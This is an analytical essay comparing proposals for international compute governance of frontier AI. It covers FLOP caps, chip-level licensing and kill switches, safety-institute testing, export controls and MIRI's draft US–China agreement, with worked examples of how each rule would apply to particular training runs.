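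This prevents a company from using distillation to get around the cap. But the company would need to know the FLOP counts of its competitors' models, which they often keep secret.

The plan is less clear about which number format to use when measuring speed. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. That implies about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100, which the chip reaches in 16-bit format, and about 10¹⁶ for each B200, which the chip comes close to only in 4-bit format. A cluster of 200 B200s could therefore be over the threshold in 4-bit format but under it in 16-bit format. The standards body to which the plan assigns the detailed accounting rules would have to settle this.

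The company, like anyone planning a run above 10²⁵ FLOP, would have to register its run with a US agency. It would report the run's total FLOP, at first through quarterly good-faith estimates and eventually with cryptographic proof attached to each output.

The chips would enforce some of the rules. Those in any fast-linked cluster above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would stop unless they regularly received permission from a "governor", a remote party that receives usage data and authorises a limited amount of computation at a time. The company's cluster is about 30 times this threshold.

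A reader of *A Narrow Path* had worried that a developer or cloud provider would hesitate to use a costly kill switch, and suggested that the regulator should hold it. Aguirre would also take the switch away from the developer, but would give it to a "governor", by default the company that sells the chips (Nvidia, for H100s). In another version Aguirre describes, several governors must sign, so that states could share control. A governor could check a chip's location by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can be at most 150 kilometres away.

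A system of risk tiers would determine what the company has to prove. A model strong in only one of autonomy, generality and intelligence, such as GPT-4, would need no approval before training. A model strong in two would need registration. For a model strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training. Before release, the developer would also need a safety case putting the risk of major harm below an authorised level, and would have to show that the model was controllable and had a kill switch nobody could remove. A general-purpose agent of the kind companies sell in 2026 would probably have to meet all the requirements for the top tier.

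The company must know its tier before training, but the tier depends on abilities that nobody can measure until afterwards. A company that expected a weak or passive model might only register it, then discover that it had needed approval. The regulator could avoid this by putting every run above a certain FLOP total in the strictest licensed tier. However, the plan sets a FLOP threshold only for its outright prohibition, which applies above 10²⁷ FLOP.

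Aguirre expects regulation to take years and would use liability in the meantime. The developer of a highly autonomous, general and capable system, and the other companies responsible for it, would be liable for harm even if they were not at fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could avoid this stricter liability by showing that a model was weak, narrow, passive, demonstrably safe or small. "Small" means no more than a tenth of the caps, or 10²⁶ FLOP, so the hypothetical run is too large to rely on the exemption. Courts could also order a company to stop training. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm and that regulation has to take over.

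The United States would first act alone, asking companies that operate there, or that use chips made there, to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The rules on registration and hardware would follow within about a year. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the IAEA. Chips would eventually send reports directly to this agency. Members would use export controls to keep advanced hardware from countries that did not join.

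The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, and it might have to do so quickly. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models followed the same trend for five years, a result that once took 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 10²⁵, the level at which the plan starts to require reports.

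### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

An article in TIME introduced the conditional treaty shortly after the 2024 US election. In that version, a company could develop more general AI if it showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below a limit such as 0.002 per cent, which the article described as the level of risk society accepts for nuclear reactors.

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten developed the idea in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which recommends provisions but does not draft treaty articles. They don't set an acceptable level of risk, but note that American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. The figure in TIME is five times stricter. Nuclear engineers can estimate such small probabilities partly because they have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail, but there is no comparable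 record for loss of control of AI.

The treaty also sets no FLOP threshold. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would choose the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review start regulating training at thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ would exceed them all. Bilge's 2023 draft treaty, which prohibits any run above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have banned it. But if the institutes copied the threshold in President Biden's executive order, which required reports only above 10²⁶ FLOP, the company could avoid the treaty by making its run slightly smaller.

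If the threshold is lower, the company could start training without a licence. Staff from a safety institute or another public body would test the model during development, at intervals the institutes approved. They would have more access than an ordinary user. With full "white-box" access, evaluators can examine the model's parameters and internal activity, and fine-tune it to see what it might do if other people modified it. The institutes could also demand a safety case.

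Accredited private auditors would examine the company's protection against theft, its procedures for managing risk and its safety culture. The idea of examining safety culture comes from the nuclear industry, where inspectors interview staff to learn how seriously they take safety. The cloud provider would have to verify the company's identity and report how much computation the company used.

If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to ensure that development paused. An international body might carry out inspections, but each state would enforce the pause on its own territory. The treaty would ideally cover military models, which the 2023 certification scheme left out. It has no exemption for an international laboratory, so even GUARD would have to submit to the tests.

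Scholefield and colleagues would track chips through sales reports, customs records and financial data. They would look for data centres through remote monitoring and energy use, and add routine and challenge inspections. Trackers built into chips would come later, because they think the technology needs more research and might require owners to modify or replace existing hardware. Aguirre, however, writes that the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version. The disagreement matters more for Aguirre's plan, which relies on the chips to enforce its rules.

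Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so its foreign counterparts would have to accept its results. China, which had no official institute of its own in early 2025, would then be bound by an American finding that an American model was safe.

### Limits in advance or pauses after a finding

The two camps were on good terms. The TIME article named Miotti among people with similar ideas. In an online discussion titled *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a contributor to *A Narrow Path* offered to help with the treaty. Aguirre endorsed *A Narrow Path* but thought it would take even more political will than *Keep the Future Human*.

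The plans differ on when a regulator should be able to stop a developer. The table shows how this difference would affect the training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | ControlAI | Keep the Future Human | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Licence | Registration, and approval of a safety plan for the most capable systems | No licence |
| During training | Regulator monitors development | Chips need repeated permission | Safety institutes test the model |
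| Who can stop the run | Regulator | Regulator, governor or court | The state, after the institutes' finding |
| Ban based on size | No figure in the briefs | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | None |
| Chips and facilities | Licence and tracking above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | On-chip controls above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | Sales and customs records, remote monitoring, inspections |

The difference is greater for larger runs. Aguirre would prohibit a run of 10²⁸ FLOP until an international decision lifted the cap, whatever evidence its developer offered. Under the conditional treaty, a company could start such a run and would have to stop only if the institutes found the risk unacceptable.

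Aguirre argues that it is dangerous to develop a system before judging whether it is deeply unsafe. A company that has spent billions on the system will want to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. The argument is strongest for loss of control, because evaluators have to run a model to test it.

Another reason to set limits in advance is that developers cannot predict exactly what a larger model will be able to do, as Miotti stressed in the Future of Life Institute interview. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI argues that thresholds should be low because nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a dangerous model. A FLOP limit is also easier for rival states to verify than a limit based on test results, because they can count chips and hours but might argue indefinitely over what a test result means.

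The case for waiting starts from the premise that FLOP is a weak measure of danger. Aguirre's cap covers any model, so it would ban a weather model that took 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. According to TIME, the conditional treaty would let climate models and other single-task systems go ahead. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) take a similar view of national regulation. They would use compute to select models for closer scrutiny, and evaluations and risk assessments to help decide which precautions a developer needs.

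Waiting may also be easier to negotiate, because governments would give up nothing until somebody found a problem. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public will respond only to evidence of actual harm, so they want companies to report incidents. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed a similar condition in 2026 for AI that automates AI research. Under its proposal, developers would have an incentive to move resources out of the riskiest work only after that work crossed a set threshold.

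Scholefield and colleagues propose testing during training to answer the objection that evaluators may discover a danger too late. If an institute tested the hypothetical model after each tenth of the run, it would see a new version roughly every ten days, and a pause would stop the model before it reached its full ability. This works if dangerous abilities grow gradually and the tests detect them, but less well if an ability appears suddenly or comes from post-training. Someone could also steal a half-trained model, so the audits of the company's security are as important to the treaty as the tests.

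The tests are unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a prompt can change a result, and that no set of tests can cover every way a model might cause harm. The UK institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not prove it dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests, among other things, a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make one with the model's help. Such a trial would be far more convincing, but it might well take longer than a 98-day training run.

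So the institutes would often be unsure, and the treaty is unclear about whether development must then pause. It says the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it also says states must pause development if the institutes determine that the model does pose one. If doubt is enough for a pause, the treaty works much like a licensing system, but if the institutes have to demonstrate the danger, the company can nearly always continue.

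Plans that set limits in advance still face this problem below the cap. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ControlAI and Aguirre also rely on safety cases, for which the evidence is just as immature. Miotti and Wasil wrote in *Taking control* that developers should ideally prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but conceded that nobody can do this yet. A strict regulator might therefore refuse every licence, and a lenient one would accept the same doubtful tests that the institutes accept.

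A later pause also requires governments to keep the means of imposing it. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how they could lose those means and considers close tracking of new chips as one way to preserve them. The conditional treaty's supply-chain rules provide for some of this tracking.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts in 2024 to respond to 98 statements. They generally agreed that regulators need several types of threshold, each for a specific purpose, but were divided over the role of training compute.

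### The safety institutes in 2026

The conditional treaty needs institutes that can examine models during training and whose findings oblige a government to act. The American and British institutes lacked that authority when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, and still lack it. They had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but with the companies' agreement.

In 2025, ControlAI was still asking Congress to make the American institute permanent by law. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and Congress has not given it the power to stop a training run. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says the Trump administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models in August 2026. The administration did not publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how much access it gives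 evaluators.

ControlAI noted in its brief that the British government had promised to turn its own institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. Britain still has no dedicated AI law. The institute gets early access to important models, but those models can change after it reviews them. In 2026 it reviewed a preliminary version of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the final version was substantially more capable. Under the treaty, the institute could have insisted on further tests as the model improved. Some later proposals would also place evaluators inside the companies.

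Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. In June, the American government used export controls to force Mythos and a related model, Fable, out of public access, a step the Center for American Progress called unprecedented. A government can evidently restrict a model without the kind of institute the treaty describes, but this one acted after Anthropic had built Mythos, which is the sequence Aguirre warned about.

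## Plans built on control of the chip supply, 2024 to 2025

Export controls, which the American government used against Mythos, are also the starting point for three plans from 2024 and 2025. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and several allies with important chip companies later joined in. The plans would also use such controls to get states to regulate AI. A state that regulated AI properly could buy the chips, but would lose access to them if it stopped. This was optional in the 2023 certification scheme, but the three later plans rely on it to keep states in compliance.

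Refusing to sell chips has no effect on those a state already owns. The three plans deal with this weakness in different ways.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group of countries with the United States and its democratic allies at its core. The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations on nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments. First, they would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes from misuse or loss of control. Second, they would share the benefits of AI, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little. Third, they would keep high-risk systems from non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

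The commitments depend on one another. The shared benefits compensate states for accepting the burden of regulation. A country outside the group could attract developers with lax rules, so members need a way to deny it the hardware. O'Keefe estimated that the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that can build the lithography machines that print their circuits.

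The plan has no FLOP threshold. Governments would watch the largest users of cloud computing to identify likely frontier developers, then test their models for dangerous capabilities. The agreement would not cover models without such capabilities. An international body would set the standards, and each state would write them into its own law. Experts from that body and from other member states would check compliance. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

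An expelled state would still have its old chips. O'Keefe saw the same danger in benefit-sharing, because a country could accept chips or a model's parameters, then leave the agreement and keep them. The risk depends on the form of the benefit, since members can cut off subsidised access to a model that runs elsewhere more easily than they can take back a data centre.

Expulsion is also a weak threat against the United States, which is home to Nvidia and most of the leading developers. O'Keefe acknowledged that the plan works best if members regulate their own industries in good faith, and that governments might be lenient with national champions or develop frontier AI themselves.

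### How Belfield's four institutions fit together

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) divides similar work among four institutions. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates as a large chip importer that does not yet have effective rules for frontier AI.

The Emirates would first need a domestic regulator. Developers would have to notify it before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and might later need its approval. They would also have to protect their models from theft, accept audits of their data centres and let independent evaluators test a model before release. A company that refused to comply would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for a frontier run.

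An International AI Agency would write common standards for such regulators and check whether states met them. It would also monitor companies and facilities directly, and might eventually inspect them, whereas the 2023 certification scheme would have assessed governments. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could examine randomly chosen chips and check only for tampering with the monitoring features. The agency would also promote AI and share its benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

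Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. The Emirates' order could go ahead if the agency found the country compliant. If the country later stopped complying, exporters would halt further shipments until it complied again.

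A chip registry would help members detect resale to a state that had failed. Belfield thinks it could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give every seller a reason to check its buyers.

The fourth institution is a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading companies, which would run frontier training itself. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and receive limited access while the United States leads. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, and release them to others once it had moved on to the next generation. The partnership could end private frontier training by buying up the chips, without the legal ban that MAGIC would have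 needed.

That creates a problem for the Secure Chips Agreement, which rewards compliance with access to the best chips, because the partnership might take them all. The Emirates could meet every standard and still receive chips a generation late. Access to the partnership's models could make up for this, but Belfield leaves open how much access countries outside the partnership would get.

Belfield also ranks the partnership against private and national projects on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements. The allies would have some influence over the United States because they could withhold chips, talent and energy from a purely American project. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection, so Belfield doubts that they could do so.

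Belfield would raise the 10²⁶ threshold over time so that supervision continued to cover only the few largest models of the day. Aguirre would lower the cap in *Keep the Future Human* as algorithms improved, because its purpose is to prevent a certain level of capability. Under a rising threshold, a model that needed close supervision one year could escape it a few years later, although it would be no less dangerous.

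### A pause built into the chips

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a cap. They give 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial cap but do not choose a figure. An expert panel would revise the cap regularly and could lower it if a new model matched the previous best on a broad set of tests while using less computation.

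The main parts would work together as follows:

1. The manufacturer registers each high-performance chip and gives it a cryptographic identifier. The registry records the chip's owner, location and declared purpose, and is updated whenever the chip changes hands.
2. A national regulator or treaty body issues a licence that lets the chip perform a limited number of operations. The licence can arrive on physical media, so the scheme also works for chips with no internet connection.
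3. The chip's firmware or hardware counts the operations. Once the chip has used up its licence, it shuts down or slows severely until the owner obtains another.
4. The authority decides whether to renew. It can refuse if the owner has moved the chip to a prohibited country or broken safety rules, or if the risk has become too high.
5. A secure processor attached to each chip enforces the cap on the whole training run. When a chip passes on an intermediate result, it attaches a receipt for the computation behind it. The processors add up the receipts from the start of the run and halt it at the cap.

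A licence limits each chip separately, so a training run that uses thousands of chips can exceed the cap before any chip needs a renewal. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 30,000 H100s from the previous section would require about 3.3 × 10²¹ operations from each chip. If each licence allowed 10²¹ operations, the chips would stop after 29 days, and the company would need three renewals to finish. By the first renewal, the run would already have reached 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the example cap.

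To stop the run in time, the authority would have to issue licences that lasted less than ten days, or less than three days for a cluster of 100,000 chips. It therefore needs to know how many chips are working together. It cannot learn this from a single chip's licence, but it could from the registry and audits of data centres.

The receipts would avoid this difficulty by counting the run directly, but Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the secure processors to need several years of research. They think firmware licensing could be ready within a year, though a well-resourced owner might tamper with the firmware or forge a licence.

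Licences would also affect chips that run AI services for customers, since these chips perform operations and would use up their licences just as training chips do. If the authority refused all renewals during an emergency, it would shut down existing services along with new training runs. To avoid that, it would have to know which chips were used for training and which for existing services.

A developer might also split a large run into parts that each stay below the cap. One possible defence is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that they cannot work efficiently as a large cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that this defence will keep working, because Google DeepMind researchers have trained models across separate sites using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, with comparable performance. The DeepMind result also weakens Miotti's argument that slow connections would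 make it inefficient to spread a forbidden run over several data centres.

### Allies first, or a pause that includes China

O'Keefe and Belfield both start with American allies, because those countries can withhold chips without anyone else's help. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join later. Belfield expects the international agency to begin without China because of US-Chinese hostility, China's objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage.

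In these two plans, the chip rules mainly address the spread of frontier AI to states outside the agreement. They also discourage members from loosening their own rules to attract business, since a member that did so could lose its chip supply. They do not end the race between the allies and China. Belfield argues that a clear allied lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners, but this holds only if the allies believe their lead is secure.

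The lead might also alarm China. Belfield writes that a rival that could not win would have to accept American dominance, negotiate or threaten to escalate, for example with cyberattacks, a blockade or military strikes. The partnership could try to reassure China by sharing some test results and perhaps accepting inspections. Even so, export controls that reduced the risk of proliferation could increase the risk of conflict.

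The Pause Button needs China to join much earlier. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could help decide which chips to register, and these countries could start the registry without China. But if they stopped their own largest training runs, Chinese developers could overtake them, so a pause would last only if Chinese chips were under the same limits. The chip rules would then address the race among members, because each could see that the others' chips stopped at the same point.

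China would be unlikely to accept licences from a US-controlled authority, because that would let a rival switch off much of its computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest publishing the design of the secure processors so that every party can check it. Belfield describes chips that would start a frontier run only after several parties had approved it. This would protect each state from secret training by the others, but would also let each veto the others' research.

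### Chips already sold and chips made elsewhere

A state could get around all three plans by using chips it bought earlier, smuggling in new ones or making its own. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them outdated. This is a good reason to think an expelled state would fall behind the leaders, but it could still become more dangerous, because old chips can do more as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a hidden stockpile could train a model of the same capability in a ninth of the time two years later.

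Al Ramiah and colleagues would control old chips through firmware updates and perhaps added secure hardware. An owner could refuse the update to avoid the limits. Governments could respond by cutting off later updates and technical support, and inspectors could visit known sites on members' territory. Governments and inspectors would have much less power over a state that had never joined, and they would first have to find the chips.

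Belfield wrote that, according to most assessments, the amount of chip smuggling was relatively small and insignificant. The American government has since shown more concern. In November 2026 it began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Qualifying American companies are exempt.

The three plans differ on the prospect of China making its own chips. Belfield judged that a Chinese supply chain independent of the allies was "years if not decades away". Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed tracking the equipment needed to build one, including lithography machines, design software and the tools for packaging chips with fast memory. They also proposed that governments set production quotas for chip factories, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled medicines. These measures could delay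 a Chinese industry that still needed foreign equipment, but would have little effect once China could make its own equipment. O'Keefe concluded that if China built an independent supply chain, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" unless it admitted China.

### American chip rules in 2026

In 2026 the United States loosened some of the controls on which these plans depend and tightened others. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a rule that took effect on 15 January. Officials now review licence applications for some chip exports to China case by case, rather than presuming they will refuse them. These exports include Nvidia's H200, which is newer than the H100. Exporters must show, among other things, that the United States has enough supply, that an American third party has tested the chips and that safeguards cover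 customers' identities and remote access.

These conditions differ from the ones Belfield wanted, which concern how the buyer's government regulates frontier training. The more chips China can buy without such regulation, the less a later agreement could offer it.

The government was also reluctant to restrict the use of chips already in operation. Holland & Knight (2026) quote official guidance that, until further notice, did not itself require "bona fide operators" of data centres to stop using advanced chips. The guidance did not define "bona fide operators".

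The largest change, in November, concerned remote use. A Chinese company can train a model on chips without importing them by renting them in another country over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said its new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter has needed a licence since 19 November if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based there. The rule applies worldwide, and to chips that a data centre later switches from permitted customers to restricted ones.

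The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, these would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days but need just over a year for 10²⁵. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for a run the size of the 2023 treaty's cap, but not enough at a single site to train a large frontier model.

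A customer might try to rent from several sites. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole, but separate operators might not know that the customer was combining their chips. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on how the rule counts sites together.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The three plans rely on the same incentive, but apply it to states instead of companies. It has the same weakness here, because an operator that expects to need no more American chips has less to lose. The fact that these customers exist suggests that Chinese factories were not yet meeting all domestic demand, although a company might also rent abroad because it is cheaper or quicker. This is only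 weak support for Belfield's estimate that independence was years or decades away.

The November rule extended chip controls to cloud computing, as O'Keefe had suggested in 2024. O'Keefe also wanted controls on the parameters of high-risk models, but the rule removed an export category that the Biden administration had created for model parameters in January 2025.

The United States adopted the rule without China's agreement. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported on 17 November that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures if Washington acted alone. The rule took effect two days later.

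## The MIRI draft agreement: chips, facilities and training runs

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues in MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement that makes the United States and China its two governing states. O'Keefe and Belfield would instead start with American allies and leave China outside. The MIRI team wants a halt that lasts until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could be decades from now. The team has since revised the text, and its main paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

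Articles II to VII contain the rules on chips, facilities and training runs, while a separate article restricts research.

Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model for that, so under the draft, members will presume that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Members can therefore use the FLOP count to decide whether a developer is pursuing superintelligence, a question that the 2023 compute-cap treaty left open.

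The presumption matters because a later article would let members respond to an attempt at superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. The presumption would apply to a company that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a translation system without permission, just as it would to a secret weapons programme.

### Two states with a veto

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, governs the agreement. The Council sets policy and the budget, appoints a Director-General and approves challenge inspections. It can act only when all its members agree. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body collects the chip registers, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the technical rules. Either state can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

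Scher and colleagues limited the Council to these two countries so that it could change the rules quickly, and because no agreement would work without them. They expect it might later admit other states with leverage over AI. Until then, the agreement's other members could join some discussions by invitation but would have no vote, even on amendments. The Netherlands, for example, might have to accept new limits on ASML's exports without having voted on them. To leave, it would have to give 12 months' notice and then give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

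The Director-General has some power to act alone in an emergency. Suppose a new technique lets developers produce a dangerous model with only 10²³ FLOP. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could lower the ban's threshold to that level on the same day. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The same procedure applies to the size limit for unmonitored clusters and to the boundaries of restricted research.

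The draft does not make clear whether a state would have to wait 30 days to block such a change, because the state's general veto over the Technical Body might apply from the start. It also does not specify whether the Director-General could reissue a change that had lapsed.

The consensus rule prevents either state from loosening a limit alone, which Scher and colleagues count as a strength. But it also lets either state block a tighter limit. Because a fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve, a state that wanted looser rules would only have to refuse every reduction.

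### The limits on training runs

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as in the 2023 treaty. Scher and colleagues chose it because they do not expect models trained within that limit to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, and because it leaves some margin for better algorithms. Leading models had already exceeded the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, used about three times as much computation, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as much.

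A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training. It covers any further training of a model that existed before the agreement, so a company could not finish a half-trained frontier model under the higher limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are free to download, and governments could not realistically stop people from using them. The draft therefore allows their use and restricts only large modifications, whereas the 2023 treaty would have banned their possession.

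Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval. Suppose a company in France, which has joined the agreement, wants to train a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, somewhat more than GPT-3 took. On 1,000 H100s at 50 per cent utilisation, the run would last about 12 days. Before it could start:

1. France would report the run to the Technical Body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Officials could examine the data only under supervision, and the system would log their access.
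2. Inspectors from the United States and China would come to the data centre. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist.
3. Both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes.

The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The company could make small changes to its method during the run, but only ones the Technical Body had approved in advance.

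The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors and does not list the grounds for refusal. China or the United States could therefore block a harmless French model indefinitely, for commercial reasons or to gain leverage in another dispute. The French company might also worry about its secrets, because the Technical Body would share information about the run with both governments. The whitelist reduces this risk somewhat, since an approved run should contain no new methods for an inspector to learn, but the training data could still be valuable.

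The Director-General can propose exceptions for work such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology. These could allow supervised training runs even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objected. This draft could therefore permit a large weather model, which Aguirre's cap would have stopped because it applied regardless of purpose.

The post-training limit applies to each run, and the draft does not specify whether several runs on the same model are added together. A company might carry out twenty runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, each below the ban, totaling 1.8 × 10²⁴. Inspectors would have to approve each of these runs and could refuse, so the gap is more serious for runs below 10²², which nobody reviews. The definition of a training run also appears to exclude computation used to generate training data with another model, which *Keep the Future Human* would count.

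### What counts as a cluster

The facility rules apply to a "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more total computing speed than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work together.

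Three servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would be a covered cluster, but two would not, because the limit applies only above 16 chips. Twenty-five gigabits a second is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre but slower than the links AI developers normally use between machines.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own a covered cluster. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about this size. The rules would therefore cover some academic groups but not people with gaming computers.

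Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000 too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A limit of 16 is therefore already ambitious, but they write that the Technical Body might have to reduce it to eight. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had described eight as clearly safe in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), according to the *Article II* page on the book's website.

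### What 16 chips can do

The cluster limit makes some of the three FLOP limits much harder to break than others. At 50 per cent utilisation in 16-bit format, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second (16 × 989 trillion × 0.5). Dividing each FLOP limit by that speed gives the times below. They would be half as long in 8-bit format, which Scher and colleagues use in their notes.

| Training total | Rule above this total | Time in 16-bit format | Time in 8-bit format |
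|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 15 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 146 days | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 4 years | 2 years |

In their notes to Article V, Scher and colleagues accept that people could use undeclared chips to pass 10²² FLOP. They do not calculate how long it would take to pass 10²³ FLOP, the limit for post-training, where the result is much less reassuring than for 10²⁴. Someone with 16 H100s, which the agreement lets them keep without monitoring, could break the post-training ban in about five months, or in less than eleven weeks using 8-bit format. Only the highest limit is therefore impractical to break with a small unmonitored cluster.

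This matters because post-training starts from an existing model. A violator could download one that took several times 10²⁴ FLOP to train and spend the five months improving it. The result would probably be far more capable than anything the same chips could produce from scratch. The memory limit would rule out some of the largest models, since the cluster must hold the whole model during training. Scher and colleagues judge that whatever 16 H100s can do in a realistic time probably poses little risk. That may be right for the models of 2025, but it depends on those models and does not follow from the arithmetic.

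Reducing the limit to eight H100-equivalents would still let a violator reach 10²³ FLOP in 146 days in 8-bit format. The limit would have to fall tenfold, from 16 to 1.6 H100-equivalents, for the post-training ban to take as long to break as the main ban. Governments would then have to monitor anyone who owned two H100s.

Better algorithms would also create pressure to lower the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. To keep pace with the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the limit would have to fall to about five after one year and 0.2 after four. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then the limit would cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is a large part of their case for restricting research.

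### Many small clusters working together

A violator might also spread a forbidden run over many sites, each too small to need monitoring. The definition already prohibits this, but enforcing the prohibition is harder. If inspectors found one site, the owner could claim it was an ordinary small cluster unconnected to any other.

The original draft relied on slow internet connections to make such a run impractical. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a closer study of the problem, based on a computer simulation and a review of published experiments. In April 2026, the study led the team to add the memory test to the definition, which had previously measured only speed.

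Nvidia's older A100 chip, for example, is about a third as fast as an H100, but its larger-memory version has the same 80 gigabytes. An owner could keep up to 50 of these A100s together without monitoring under the speed test alone, but the memory test reduces that limit to 16.

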